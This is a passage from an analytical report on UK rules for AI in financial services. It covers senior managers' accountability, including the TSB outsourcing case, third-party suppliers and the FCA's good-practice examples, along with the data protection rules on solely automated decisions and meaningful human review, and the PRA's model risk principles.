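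Some newer tools are harder for a senior manager to oversee. A firm that uses a language model to handle complaints cannot list in advance everything the model might write to a customer. Testing can show how often serious errors occur in a sample, but not what the worst one will be. Addleshaw Goddard says that training and expert advice take time and money, and that detailed checks may be unrealistic where a supplier keeps its tool's workings secret. The manager can still measure results, limit what the tool may decide, or avoid using it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. The FCA could fairly criticise a manager who did none of these, even if the supplier refused to explain how the tool works.

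### The TSB migration

The closest precedent involves a banking system that contained no AI. TSB, a high-street bank, had been renting its systems from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved its 5.2 million customers to a new platform. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the platform and was to run it with dozens of subcontractors.

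Customers' data moved across correctly, but the platform began to fail as soon as people used it. Customers could not get into their accounts or make payments, and the problems spread to branches and telephone banking. TSB did not return to normal until December. It received more than 225,000 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined it a total of £48.65 million.

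In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer and held the chief operations function, SMF24. It reduced the fine by 30 per cent, from £116,600 to £81,620, because he settled. The PRA found that he had broken the senior managers' conduct rule on compliance because he did not take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing properly.

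Before the move, SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready to run the platform. According to the PRA's final notice, Abarca relied on its assurances without ensuring that TSB had adequate evidence for them. Some of the subcontractors' confirmations described work they expected to complete rather than work they had completed. The PRA also criticised Abarca for not ensuring that TSB formally reassessed, as the programme went on, whether SABIS had the ability and capacity to do the work. A separate investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May, commissioned by TSB's board, found that technical testing had covered only one of the platform's two data centres.

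The PRA's case was that Abarca, who did not write the faulty software or run the data centres, accepted another company's word when a reasonable person in his post would have asked for proof. A senior manager who approves an AI model because the supplier's brochure reports 97 per cent accuracy is in a similar position. They need to know whose customers the supplier tested it on, what counted as accurate, and whether the version in the test is the one the firm will use.

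The precedent is less helpful in other ways. A migration has a date, so Abarca had an obvious time to demand evidence or ask for a delay. There is no such time when a credit model goes wrong long after its approval. SABIS also belonged to the same group as TSB, whereas a small lender has much less influence over a large AI developer. The regulators announced no penalty against any other TSB executive, although the failure disrupted almost everything the bank did for its customers. This gives a little comfort to managers outside the technology department, whom Addleshaw Goddard has warned not to rely on their colleagues' responsibility for IT. But the PRA was concerned with outsourcing controls, which were Abarca's job, and a case about unfair refusals would more naturally start with the person in charge of lending.

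### Models bought from a supplier

As a general rule, a firm remains responsible for a task it outsources. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules in SYSC 8, a firm that outsources an important function must still meet all its regulatory obligations. Likewise, under the PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, boards and senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities.

A lender outsources part of its business when a supplier assesses loan applications for it, but licensing software and running it on the lender's own computers may not technically count as outsourcing. The PRA expects banks to control the risks of both arrangements, so the distinction should make little difference to a senior manager.

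About a third of the AI applications in UK financial services come from outside suppliers, according to Ropes & Gray. The law firm also cites a joint blog post from June 2025 in which the FCA and the ICO said firms were worried about who is responsible when a third party's AI tool makes automated decisions about their customers. Some had held back from using such tools because of the senior managers regime. That caution may be sensible if a firm cannot check the tool, but customers lose out if the firm could have checked it and held back only because its executives were unsure what the FCA would accept.

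A lender that wants to buy an income-checking program could first test it on several thousand old applications for which the lender already knows the right answer. It could break the results down by type of job, method of payment and age, since a good average may hide a bad result for one group. The contract should require the supplier to warn the lender before changing the program, report incidents and let the lender inspect relevant records. Ropes & Gray recommends such terms, along with controls on subcontractors and a plan for ending the contract. Once the program is running, somebody at the lender needs to repeat the tests, because the supplier's own monitoring may not cover that lender's customers.

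Large suppliers often offer every customer the same standard contract. If a supplier refuses to give notice of changes, a reasonable manager might test the program more often, or use it only to approve loans and send proposed refusals to staff. The manager cannot make the supplier more open but can decide how much harm to risk by relying on the supplier's assurances. The industry body TheCityUK asked the FCA to clarify how the senior managers regime applies when supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. The basic rule is already clear, but firms have less guidance on what to do when a supplier refuses the checks that a careful buyer would want.

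The FCA has started to address suppliers more directly. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) describes what the FCA expects of technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services, as well as of the firms it regulates. But the regulated firm is still the easiest party to hold to account.

### Suppliers that many firms depend on

A lender can test a model it uses, but it can do little about a cloud company whose failure would stop hundreds of firms at once. Parliament addressed this risk in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which created a regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if the failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then make rules for its services to financial firms,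 gather information from it and take action if it breaks those rules. Their first rules took effect in January 2025 and include requirements on risk management, testing and incident reporting.

The rules for critical third parties apply only once the Treasury has designated a provider. Addleshaw Goddard's overview of AI regulation said that the Treasury had designated none, and this was still true in May 2026. In January, the Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). *AI in financial services – regulators' response 'too slow'* (2026), by the law firm RPC, noted that the European supervisory authorities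 had already published a list of 19 designated third parties in November 2025.

Designating a supplier would give senior managers limited help. Regulators would have direct access to a supplier that may ignore questions from a single customer, and the supplier would have to tell firms about serious incidents. But the regime mainly aims to keep important services running. A cloud provider could meet every requirement while a lender used the provider's computers to run a model that wrongly refused loans to people who are paid weekly. A manager would still have to check the model and could not treat the supplier's designation as proof of quality.

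### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard has devised a hard case to test what "reasonable steps" means. A senior manager decides to introduce an AI tool that handles customers' cases. The tool did well in tests and made decisions much faster in a pilot. Advisers warn that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of technological limits that nobody can yet overcome. The firm puts safeguards in place, but they are imperfect. After the launch, the average case takes two days instead of a month. The customer gets the same outcome as before in 95 per cent of cases, but in the rest the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

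The law firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the present regime. The manager had good intentions, relied on evidence, took advice and tried to reduce a known risk. Nineteen in twenty customers receive the same answer almost a month sooner, which could matter a lot to someone waiting for an insurance payment. Keeping the old process would also have harmed people through delay, although nobody would have called that an AI failure. Every way of making decisions sometimes goes wrong. If managers were liable whenever a known risk materialised, a prudent manager would never replace a slow process with a better one, and customers would be worse off.

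The word "deliberate" in COCON 3.1 complicates the case, because the manager certainly meant to introduce the tool. On the more natural reading, that alone does not make the manager culpable, because the manager did not deliberately harm anyone. The case should therefore depend on whether the decision to introduce the tool met a reasonable standard.

On the other side, the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, and the manager's advisers had warned of some. Faster decisions for some customers do not obviously excuse serious harm to others, particularly if those harmed are mostly elderly, ill or short of money. Speed also increases the damage. If the firm handles 1,000 cases a week, about 50 customers are badly treated every week. A manager who checks results weekly might stop the harm after the first 50 cases, while one who waits for a quarterly report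 would learn of it after about 650.

Much also depends on what the firm measured in the pilot. If one case in twenty fails, a pilot of 20 cases has about a 36 per cent chance of containing no failures, so a small trial could easily mislead a careful manager. In a pilot of 100 cases, the chance falls below 1 per cent. At that failure rate, a firm that tried the tool on several hundred typical cases and saw no serious failures probably looked only at speed or did not check the outcomes properly. An innocent explanation is that the failures affect a kind of customer who was missing from the pilot. It then matters whether a reasonable manager would have noticed that group's absence.

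On the facts as Addleshaw Goddard gives them, the decision to launch looks defensible, but the manager's conduct in the following weeks is harder to judge. The duty of responsibility covers steps to stop a breach as well as to prevent one, and a warning that a tool may behave unexpectedly is a strong reason to watch it closely. If the manager had people review a random sample of cases every week, found the failures in the second week and sent similar cases back to staff, a regulator would struggle to show that a competent person would have done more. If the manager kept the tool running for a year because the average looked good, good intentions at the launch would be a poor defence. In either case, the firm would owe the harmed customers a proper response, because their right to complain does not depend on whether the manager was at fault.

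### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Parliament's Treasury Committee addressed the uncertainty in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. It concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. According to Ropes & Gray, the Committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

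During the inquiry, the FCA told MPs that individuals in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. This describes the regime's purpose fairly but overstates its effect, because a senior manager is liable for falling short of a reasonable standard, and customers can be harmed even when everyone meets it. The phrase also made the lack of guidance seem more serious. The Committee had heard that managers found some AI tools hard to assess, and Addleshaw Goddard reads the evidence as showing that fear of personal liability may have discouraged firms from using AI. If so, vague rules were affecting firms' behaviour before the FCA had brought a case.

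The Committee asked for comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026. The guidance was to explain what assurance senior managers need and how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI. The Committee also recommended stress tests in which regulators and firms would work through a market shock caused or worsened by AI.

The replies appeared on 16 April in the Committee's Seventh Special Report. All three authorities rejected the "wait-and-see" label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They said existing rules applied to AI and they would intervene in proportion to the risk. The Treasury said it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost.

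Regulation Tomorrow lists the work the authorities offered as evidence. The Bank pointed to its principles on model risk, the PRA's decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and simulations of whether AI trading agents might act alike and worsen a market crisis. The FCA pointed to a year of discussions with firms and to its Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can test AI with realistic data and extra computing power. It also pointed to its 2024 *AI Update*, which matched the government's principles to the FCA's existing rules.

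The authorities were clearly doing more than waiting, but very little of this work would help the lending director decide how much testing is enough. The simulations concern the stability of markets, and the sandbox helps firms that choose to take part. The *AI Update* mostly identifies which rules apply. The Committee had asked what those rules require of a person, and its criticism was justified on that narrower point.

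In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were somewhat more specific about AI-assisted cyber attacks. They warned in a joint statement that the most advanced AI models could already outperform a skilled hacker, working faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. According to Ropes & Gray, the statement said that boards and senior managers should understand these risks well enough to direct investment, and that firms should fix security weaknesses more quickly. It only repeated existing expectations. Even so, a chief operations officer who took no interest in such attacks after the statement would find it harder to argue that they had acted reasonably.

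### The October 2026 examples

The FCA decided to respond to the request for guidance by publishing examples of what firms were doing well and badly. In May it reopened an online survey, the AI Input Zone, to ask the industry what good practice looked like. Henrike Mueller, who manages the FCA's AI strategy team, said in June that the publication needed to "answer the most urgent questions", FOW reported. The FCA published the examples on 19 October.

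Latham & Watkins's summary on LawFuel identifies three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), an article based on a media alert, reports that the FCA found governance lagging behind the use of AI, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) highlights the warning about suppliers.

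These are much the same weaknesses that the PRA found at TSB, and they match several factors in the penalties manual. The examples add no requirement, but they can affect a case against an individual because the manual's factors include what a manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns. Before October, a manager could say that the FCA had never described unclear responsibility for an AI system as a common failing, but that is no longer true. Ropes & Gray had predicted in the spring that examples of good practice would influence supervisors' questions, and Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny of firms' use of AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* suggests that enforcement could follow.

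Examples collected from firms can help define reasonable steps. The legal test compares a manager with competent people in similar posts, so evidence of what those people do is directly relevant, and the examples describe steps that firms have already managed to take. But if most lenders do not check what happens to the people they refuse, a survey of current practice may not reveal the omission. The FCA can correct for this by labelling common habits as poor practice, and its criticism of monitoring suggests it was willing to do so.

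The publication only partly meets the Committee's request. It appeared more than two months before the deadline, covers both consumer protection and accountability, and is practical in that it draws on real cases. However, it is a collection of examples rather than comprehensive guidance, and it does not set the level of assurance that a senior manager needs. David Rundle complained in Investment Week that the examples clarify little, while Latham & Watkins found them helpful. Both could be right, because good examples can help a compliance department improve its procedures but still leave an executive unsure whether following them would be a defence.

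Not all firms want the FCA to go further. TheCityUK found that some of its members favoured non-binding examples based on particular scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the rules for senior managers will stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA could make that clarification more useful by taking a case like Addleshaw Goddard's, adding details of the pilot and the monitoring, and saying whether it thinks the manager took reasonable steps. The lending director could then compare their own decisions with the example before a model goes wrong, although the example would not bind a tribunal or cover every system.

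## When data protection law requires a human in the decision

A lender can satisfy the FCA without a person reviewing a particular loan application. Data protection law comes closest to requiring a human in each decision, but since 5 February 2026 it has required one in fewer cases. In most cases, a firm may now let a model refuse an applicant without human involvement, provided the applicant can have a person review the refusal afterwards.

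### From a general bar to permission with safeguards

The old rule, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), came from EU law. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer made alone, if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A firm could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.

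Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines the decisions the rules cover, Article 22B restricts some of them, and Article 22C lists the safeguards a firm must provide whenever it makes a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State adjust the definitions and add to the safeguards through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

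For ordinary lending, the change is smaller than it sounds. Under the old rule, a lender could often argue that an instant decision was necessary for entering into a loan contract. An applicant refused on that basis could already ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The new law adds an express right to information about the decision.

The change matters more for decisions that fitted the exceptions badly, such as automatically freezing an account because a payment looks suspicious. A bank no longer needs an exception for this, but it still needs a lawful basis. It will often rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the customer's. The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including the prevention of crime, for which a firm can skip that weighing. Article 22B forbids firms to rely on this list for solely automated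 significant decisions, so a bank that freezes accounts with no human involved cannot cite crime prevention as a legitimate interest without weighing it against the customer's interests.

### Whether there is a decision, and whether it is significant

The legislation does not define "decision". The ICO interprets the word broadly in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, part of its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM). It treats a decision as a conclusion that is reached after some consideration or analysis and may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. A lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses someone's rental history and payment behaviour and then blocks them from renting an expensive property. A shop's website that rejects a type of payment card does not, because it is only applying a rule that a human has already set.

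A credit model is clearly covered, like the lettings platform, but simpler systems are harder to classify. For example, a lender might automatically refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. A human set the rule, but applying it also involves assessing a person's reliability from their financial history. The ICO says in *What is ADM?* (2026) that a system need not use AI or a complex algorithm to be covered. A cautious lender would therefore treat the refusal as a decision, especially since a traditional scorecard is little more than a few dozen such rules added together.

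The decision must also be significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, and says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can also qualify. In its draft, the ICO tells firms to consider the effect on a person's finances, housing, work and health, among other things. A film recommendation would not usually have a significant enough effect.

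The definition of a significant decision covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. The Act's parallel rules for the police refer to an "adverse" legal effect, but Article 22A omits that word. An automatic loan approval creates a contract and a debt, so it may well be a significant decision too. This could help a borrower whom a model approved for a loan they had no hope of repaying.

A firm may not know which customers a decision will affect badly. Cutting a credit limit by £500 may mean nothing to one customer and leave another unable to pay for food. The ICO expects a firm to give everyone the safeguards unless it is confident that it can tell the two groups apart.

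### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The next part of the test is whether the decision is solely automated, which under Article 22A means there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as whether they will repay a loan. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further.

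The ICO's draft guidance fills in much of what is missing. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where their view can affect the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind it.

These criteria apply to each decision, so if an employee checks one refusal in 20, the other 19 are still solely automated. The ICO also wants firms to keep a record of what the employee did.

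The person must act while they can still change the decision, before the firm applies it to the customer. An employee who reviews refusals the morning after the lender has emailed them to customers is too late, even if the review is careful.

The ICO rejects the argument, sometimes made by firms, that every automated decision involves humans because humans designed the model and chose the score below which it refuses people. Design work happens long before the model assesses any particular applicant, so the designer cannot have considered that person's case. Typing an applicant's details into the system does not count as human involvement either. These exclusions are sensible, because without them no decision would ever be solely automated and Article 22A would have no purpose. They also separate data protection law from the senior managers regime, under which the people who approved the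 model and set the cut-off may bear substantial responsibility.

The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Firms must ensure that human involvement is active and comes in time. In the draft, the ICO introduces the criteria on authority, training and data with "should" and describes them as non-exhaustive. A lender could in theory miss one of these criteria and still show that its reviewer made a real difference, but it would need good evidence.

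### Ninety seconds a file

Suppose a lender is uneasy about letting its model decide applications alone, so it hires a reviewer. The model scores each application and recommends a result, which the reviewer confirms or changes before the lender tells the applicant. She clears 300 files in a 7.5-hour working day, which gives her an average of 90 seconds per file if she takes no breaks.

No rule sets a minimum time for a review, and 90 seconds can be enough. If the file is one page and the only doubt is whether two addresses match, the reviewer may settle it in 30 seconds. But if the file contains three months of bank statements with 180 transactions, 90 seconds gives her half a second for each, so she cannot have read them. Her authority and the information on her screen also matter, as the table shows for a month in which she handles 6,000 files.

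| What the reviewer can see and do | Files she changes in a month | Probable status of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| She sees only the score and the recommendation, and needs a manager's permission to disagree | 0 | Solely automated |
| She sees a short application, proof of income and the model's main reasons, and can change the result herself | 40 | Meaningful involvement in most files |
| She has the same authority, but most files include long bank statements that she has no time to read | 40 | Doubtful, and solely automated where the answer was in the statements |
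| She has full information and authority, but sees refusals only after the applicants have received them | 40 | Solely automated, because she is too late |

The number of files she changes is useful evidence, but it can mislead. If the model makes the right recommendation 99.5 per cent of the time, a careful reviewer would change only one or two files a day, and on some days none. Over a month of 6,000 files, she should change about 30. If she has changed none, either the model is extraordinarily good or she is approving whatever it recommends. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised the ICO's view that firms should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated.

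The ICO also thought in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they would not be penalised for overriding the system. Penalties can be subtle. Suppose the reviewer has to spend ten minutes writing a justification every time she disagrees with the model. Six disagreements in a day take an hour, which leaves about 80 seconds for each of the other files. If her bonus depends on finishing all 300, she has a good reason to agree with the model, even though she has the authority on paper to override it.

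Her involvement becomes nominal when she could not realistically have reached a different result in the file in front of her, whether because she lacked the time, the facts or the power. That is a judgement about each file, so one queue can contain both kinds of decision. (Whether reviewers catch errors even under good conditions is a separate question, which psychologists have tested in experiments.)

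If 240 of the 300 files are clear-cut, the lender would do better to let the model decide them openly and give those applicants the safeguards in Article 22C. The reviewer then has seven and a half minutes for each of the remaining 60. The new law allows this, and although a human reviews fewer files, the process probably involves more human judgement. A lender that insists on a human for every file may end up making 300 solely automated decisions with no safeguards for any of them, because it believes it does not need any.

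### Scores that somebody else relies on

Many lenders base their decisions partly on scores they buy from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

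The EU court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision under the EU's Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The EU court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the applicant would have the relevant rights only against the bank, which did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

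Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the EU court made it after the end of 2020. The ruling also interpreted the old Article 22, which Parliament has since replaced. A UK lender that offers loans to people in the EU may still have to comply with the EU version of Article 22 for those customers.

Until a UK court considers the point, no one can be sure whether the new wording leads to the same result. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion that may influence what others do, which seems wide enough to include a credit score. But Article 22A refers to human involvement in "the taking of the decision", which more naturally describes the lender's refusal than the bureau's calculation. Arnold & Porter read the ICO's position as placing the duties on the organisation that uses an output to decide about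 someone, whoever built the tool. This reading seems more likely to prevail.

Whether the score counts as a decision affects what a human reviewer can achieve. If the lender's refusal is the only decision, a reviewer who properly considers the file takes it outside the rules. If the score is also a decision, the lender's review comes too late to change how the bureau made it, and the bureau would owe the applicant safeguards too. Even if no UK court follows the ruling, the German evidence is a useful warning that a reviewer who refuses nearly everyone with a low score adds little to the score. The Act expressly requires a firm to consider how much profiling contributed to the decision.

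### Sensitive data, where a human may be compulsory

Article 22B keeps something like the old bar for special category data, which includes data about health, racial or ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, a firm may not leave it wholly to a machine unless it meets one of these conditions:

- the person has explicitly consented to all the processing of personal data on which the decision is based; or
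- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case there is a substantial public interest in using the data.

A firm that meets neither condition must involve a human meaningfully in the decision or stop using the data. A firm that wants to rely on a recognised legitimate interest faces the same choice. These are the main situations in which the UK GDPR can require human involvement before a decision takes effect. Even with a human involved, the firm must still comply with the separate rules on whether it can use sensitive data at all.

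Insurers face this problem most often, because underwriters use health data. Lenders can face it by accident, when a program that reads bank statements finds a union subscription, a monthly gift to a mosque or payments to a fertility clinic. In *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that an inference from such details counts as special category data if the firm intends to draw it or to treat someone differently because of it, even if the firm is not confident that the inference is right.

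The ICO's example shows how easily firms can fall within the rule. A financial firm looks for fraud by comparing bank accounts, card sales, social media and other records. At that scale, it finds that it is processing information about people's health and union membership, even though it isn't looking for either. It therefore needs to meet a condition in Article 22B, probably by showing that the law authorises the decision and that the processing is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts. A lender that uses a program to check income may find it harder to show a substantial public interest in its loan decisions. It would be safer for the lender to remove transactions that reveal this kind of information before they reach the model.

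### What a customer can demand afterwards

When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires four safeguards from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the firm is making the decision and determines whether Article 22C applies. If the decision was solely automated, the affected person can ask for human intervention afterwards. The reviewer must be able to change the result, and should have suitable training and see all the data the system used, along with anything new the customer has sent. A firm cannot substitute its own spot checks for this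 review, because the customer has the right to start the process.

The information has to be about the particular decision, so a general paragraph about credit scoring in a privacy notice is not enough. The ICO suggests that a person refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender should also say whether data from another organisation, such as a credit bureau, influenced the result.

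This safeguard could have stopped the mistaken refusals at the invented lender whose new program recorded weekly wages as monthly ones. An applicant who earns £480 a week earns about £2,080 a month. If the lender had told her when it refused her that it had calculated her income as £480 a month, she would have seen the mistake at once. So would most of the other people wrongly refused, and the lender would probably have learned of the fault within days, without anyone there having to understand the model.

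The other safeguards are weaker without that information. An applicant told only that she "did not meet our lending criteria" cannot tell that the lender used the wrong income figure, and a reviewer who looks at the same figure will probably confirm the refusal. The ICO also expects firms to monitor what happens when people ask for a review. If reviewers often change the result, the model may have a problem that also affects people who never asked for one.

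A firm must act on a request without undue delay and within a month, but it can take up to two months more if the request is complex or the person has made several. Someone borrowing for a new kitchen may be able to wait that long, but a customer whose bank has wrongly frozen the account that receives her wages could miss a rent payment long before the deadline. Human intervention does not guarantee a better answer either, because the lender may consider the case properly and refuse again. A customer who is still unhappy can complain separately to the ombudsman.

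If a firm ignores these duties, the ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties fall on the organisation, and the ICO, unlike the FCA, has no list of named executives to hold responsible. A lending director who let the safeguards lapse would still have to explain the lapse to the FCA.

### How firms apply the test

Firms can avoid all four safeguards by concluding that a human took a meaningful part, so the protection depends heavily on firms judging this honestly. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment accompanying the ICO's guidance, reports that among UK organisations that have adopted AI, 84 per cent say they check its outputs, 67 per cent report significant checking and 2 per cent say nobody oversees it. These figures are self-reported and cover AI of every kind, and "significant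 checking" could describe a reviewer who has only 90 seconds for each file.

The impact assessment cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75 per cent of financial firms used AI, and reports that 55 per cent of the applications involved automated decision-making. Only 2 per cent of those automated uses were fully autonomous. The survey evidently used "automated decision-making" more loosely than the ICO, which means decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Under the ICO's definition, the 2 per cent ought to be close to 100. Nearly all the automated systems in the survey have a human somewhere, but the figures do not measure how many of those humans make a difference to the decision. About 62 per cent of the uses were of low importance to the firm, but the rest include credit scoring.

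The most detailed evidence of actual practice comes from recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. Arnold & Porter add that several did not know this or did not acknowledge it. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that employers also applied the safeguards inconsistently and that many told candidates too little about how the process worked.

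Thirty employers are a small sample, and banks have much more experience of supervision than the average recruiter, but they could easily make the mistake the ICO found. A manager sees a colleague in the process, assumes that a person is making the decision and never asks what the colleague can change. Banks have the same incentive to assume this, because it spares them from explaining each refusal.

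### The unfinished guidance and the planned code

The guidance on automated decisions that would settle some of these questions was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Arnold & Porter expected a final version in the summer. The ICO later gave the date as "Winter 2026" in the timetable on its *Technology* page. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the regulator still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) reports that a new Information Commission has meanwhile replaced the Information Commissioner's Office, though it still uses the initials ICO.

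Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which Arnold & Porter expect to take effect in 2027. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that its guidance will inform the code. The ICO will also use the responses to a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November.

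Arnold & Porter say that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases and that the ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law. This is compatible with the minister Ian Murray's description of such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance", in an April letter to a parliamentary committee chair quoted by the website Beyond the Vote (2026). A lender that departs from the code will not automatically have broken the law, but it will need to persuade a judge that it complied in some other way. That gives the code more weight than the FCA's published examples of good practice.

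Until then, firms are working from a new Act and a draft. A lender that follows the draft's criteria on human involvement takes little risk, because their main idea, that human review must be more than a token step, has been the ICO's position since at least 2019. Details such as where a simple rule becomes a decision could still change.

### The arguments over the relaxation

Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles to innovation. Automated decisions can help customers as well as firms. The ICO's draft guidance accepts that they are faster and more consistent than decisions by different employees, and that a firm can audit and improve the criteria behind them. Automation also lets a small lender handle many more applications than its staff could read, which may give borrowers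 more choice.

The old ban also gave firms that could not find an exception a perverse incentive to add a human reviewer who did very little. A nominal reviewer was cheaper than a real one, and the difference might go unnoticed. The new law weakens this incentive by letting a firm admit that its decisions are fully automated, provided it applies the safeguards. Some incentive remains because the safeguards also cost money.

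Evidence that the old rules held businesses back is weaker. The impact assessment cites surveys in which 34 per cent of larger firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI, and 37 per cent of business leaders had no plans to adopt it, largely because the rules were unclear. But the government could have addressed that uncertainty by clarifying the rules without relaxing them. The new rules may also be no simpler. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls the draft guidance "relatively dense", partly because it must cover both the relaxed rules and the stricter ones for sensitive data.

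Opponents of the change can point out that a person refused by a firm now usually has to notice that something is wrong and ask for help, whereas the old rule required the firm to justify leaving humans out before it made any decision. The ICO acknowledges in its impact assessment that people often do not know when a firm has used an automated decision or what data went into it, and that they suffer much of the harm when it goes wrong. It adds in its guidance that people in financial difficulty and people with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision. They are also among those whom a wrong refusal can hurt most. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91 per cent of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement.

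At the invented lender, about 3.5 per cent of the people wrongly refused complained about the income figure. A right that depends on complaints would have left the rest without a loan unless the lender had looked for the pattern. The old rule would not have helped them either, because the lender could probably have relied on the contract exception, and a reviewer who saw the same wrong figure would have refused most of them again.

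For lending, the relaxation removed less protection than its critics fear, and sending a specific explanation with every refusal would do more good than restoring the old restriction. The critics have a stronger case on account freezes, because a review a month later may be useless. The government could address both problems without another Act, because Article 22D allows it to specify how and when firms must provide the safeguards. Regulations could require a lender to state the income figure it used, or a bank to have someone review a frozen account within a day or two.

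## How firms keep human control of models and trading algorithms

The larger banks keep their models working properly through model risk management, their process for listing, testing, approving, monitoring and withdrawing the models they rely on. The senior managers regime identifies who answers for a lending model, and data protection law sets out when a person must consider an individual case, but neither covers how to maintain the model from month to month. Firms that trade by computer must follow more detailed rules, one of which requires a designated person to authorise an algorithm before the firm uses it.

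### The PRA's principles for banks

The PRA's supervisory statement *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023, took effect on 17 May 2024. It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into an output. Under this definition, a model can be a neural network or a spreadsheet that forecasts mortgage arrears. The PRA regards every model's output as uncertain, because models simplify the world and rest on limited observations. A bank therefore has to check whether a model suits the decision, as well as whether its code runs correctly.

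The statement has five principles:

- **Identification.** The bank keeps an inventory of its models and sorts them into tiers according to their importance and complexity.
- **Governance.** The board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, approves the policy and appoints an accountable individual.
- **Development, implementation and use.** Developers test the data, assumptions and results, and document the model well enough for an outside expert to reproduce them.
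- **Independent validation.** People with no stake in the model challenge it before the bank uses it and at intervals afterwards.
- **Mitigants.** The bank has procedures for adjusting, restricting or stopping a model that performs badly.

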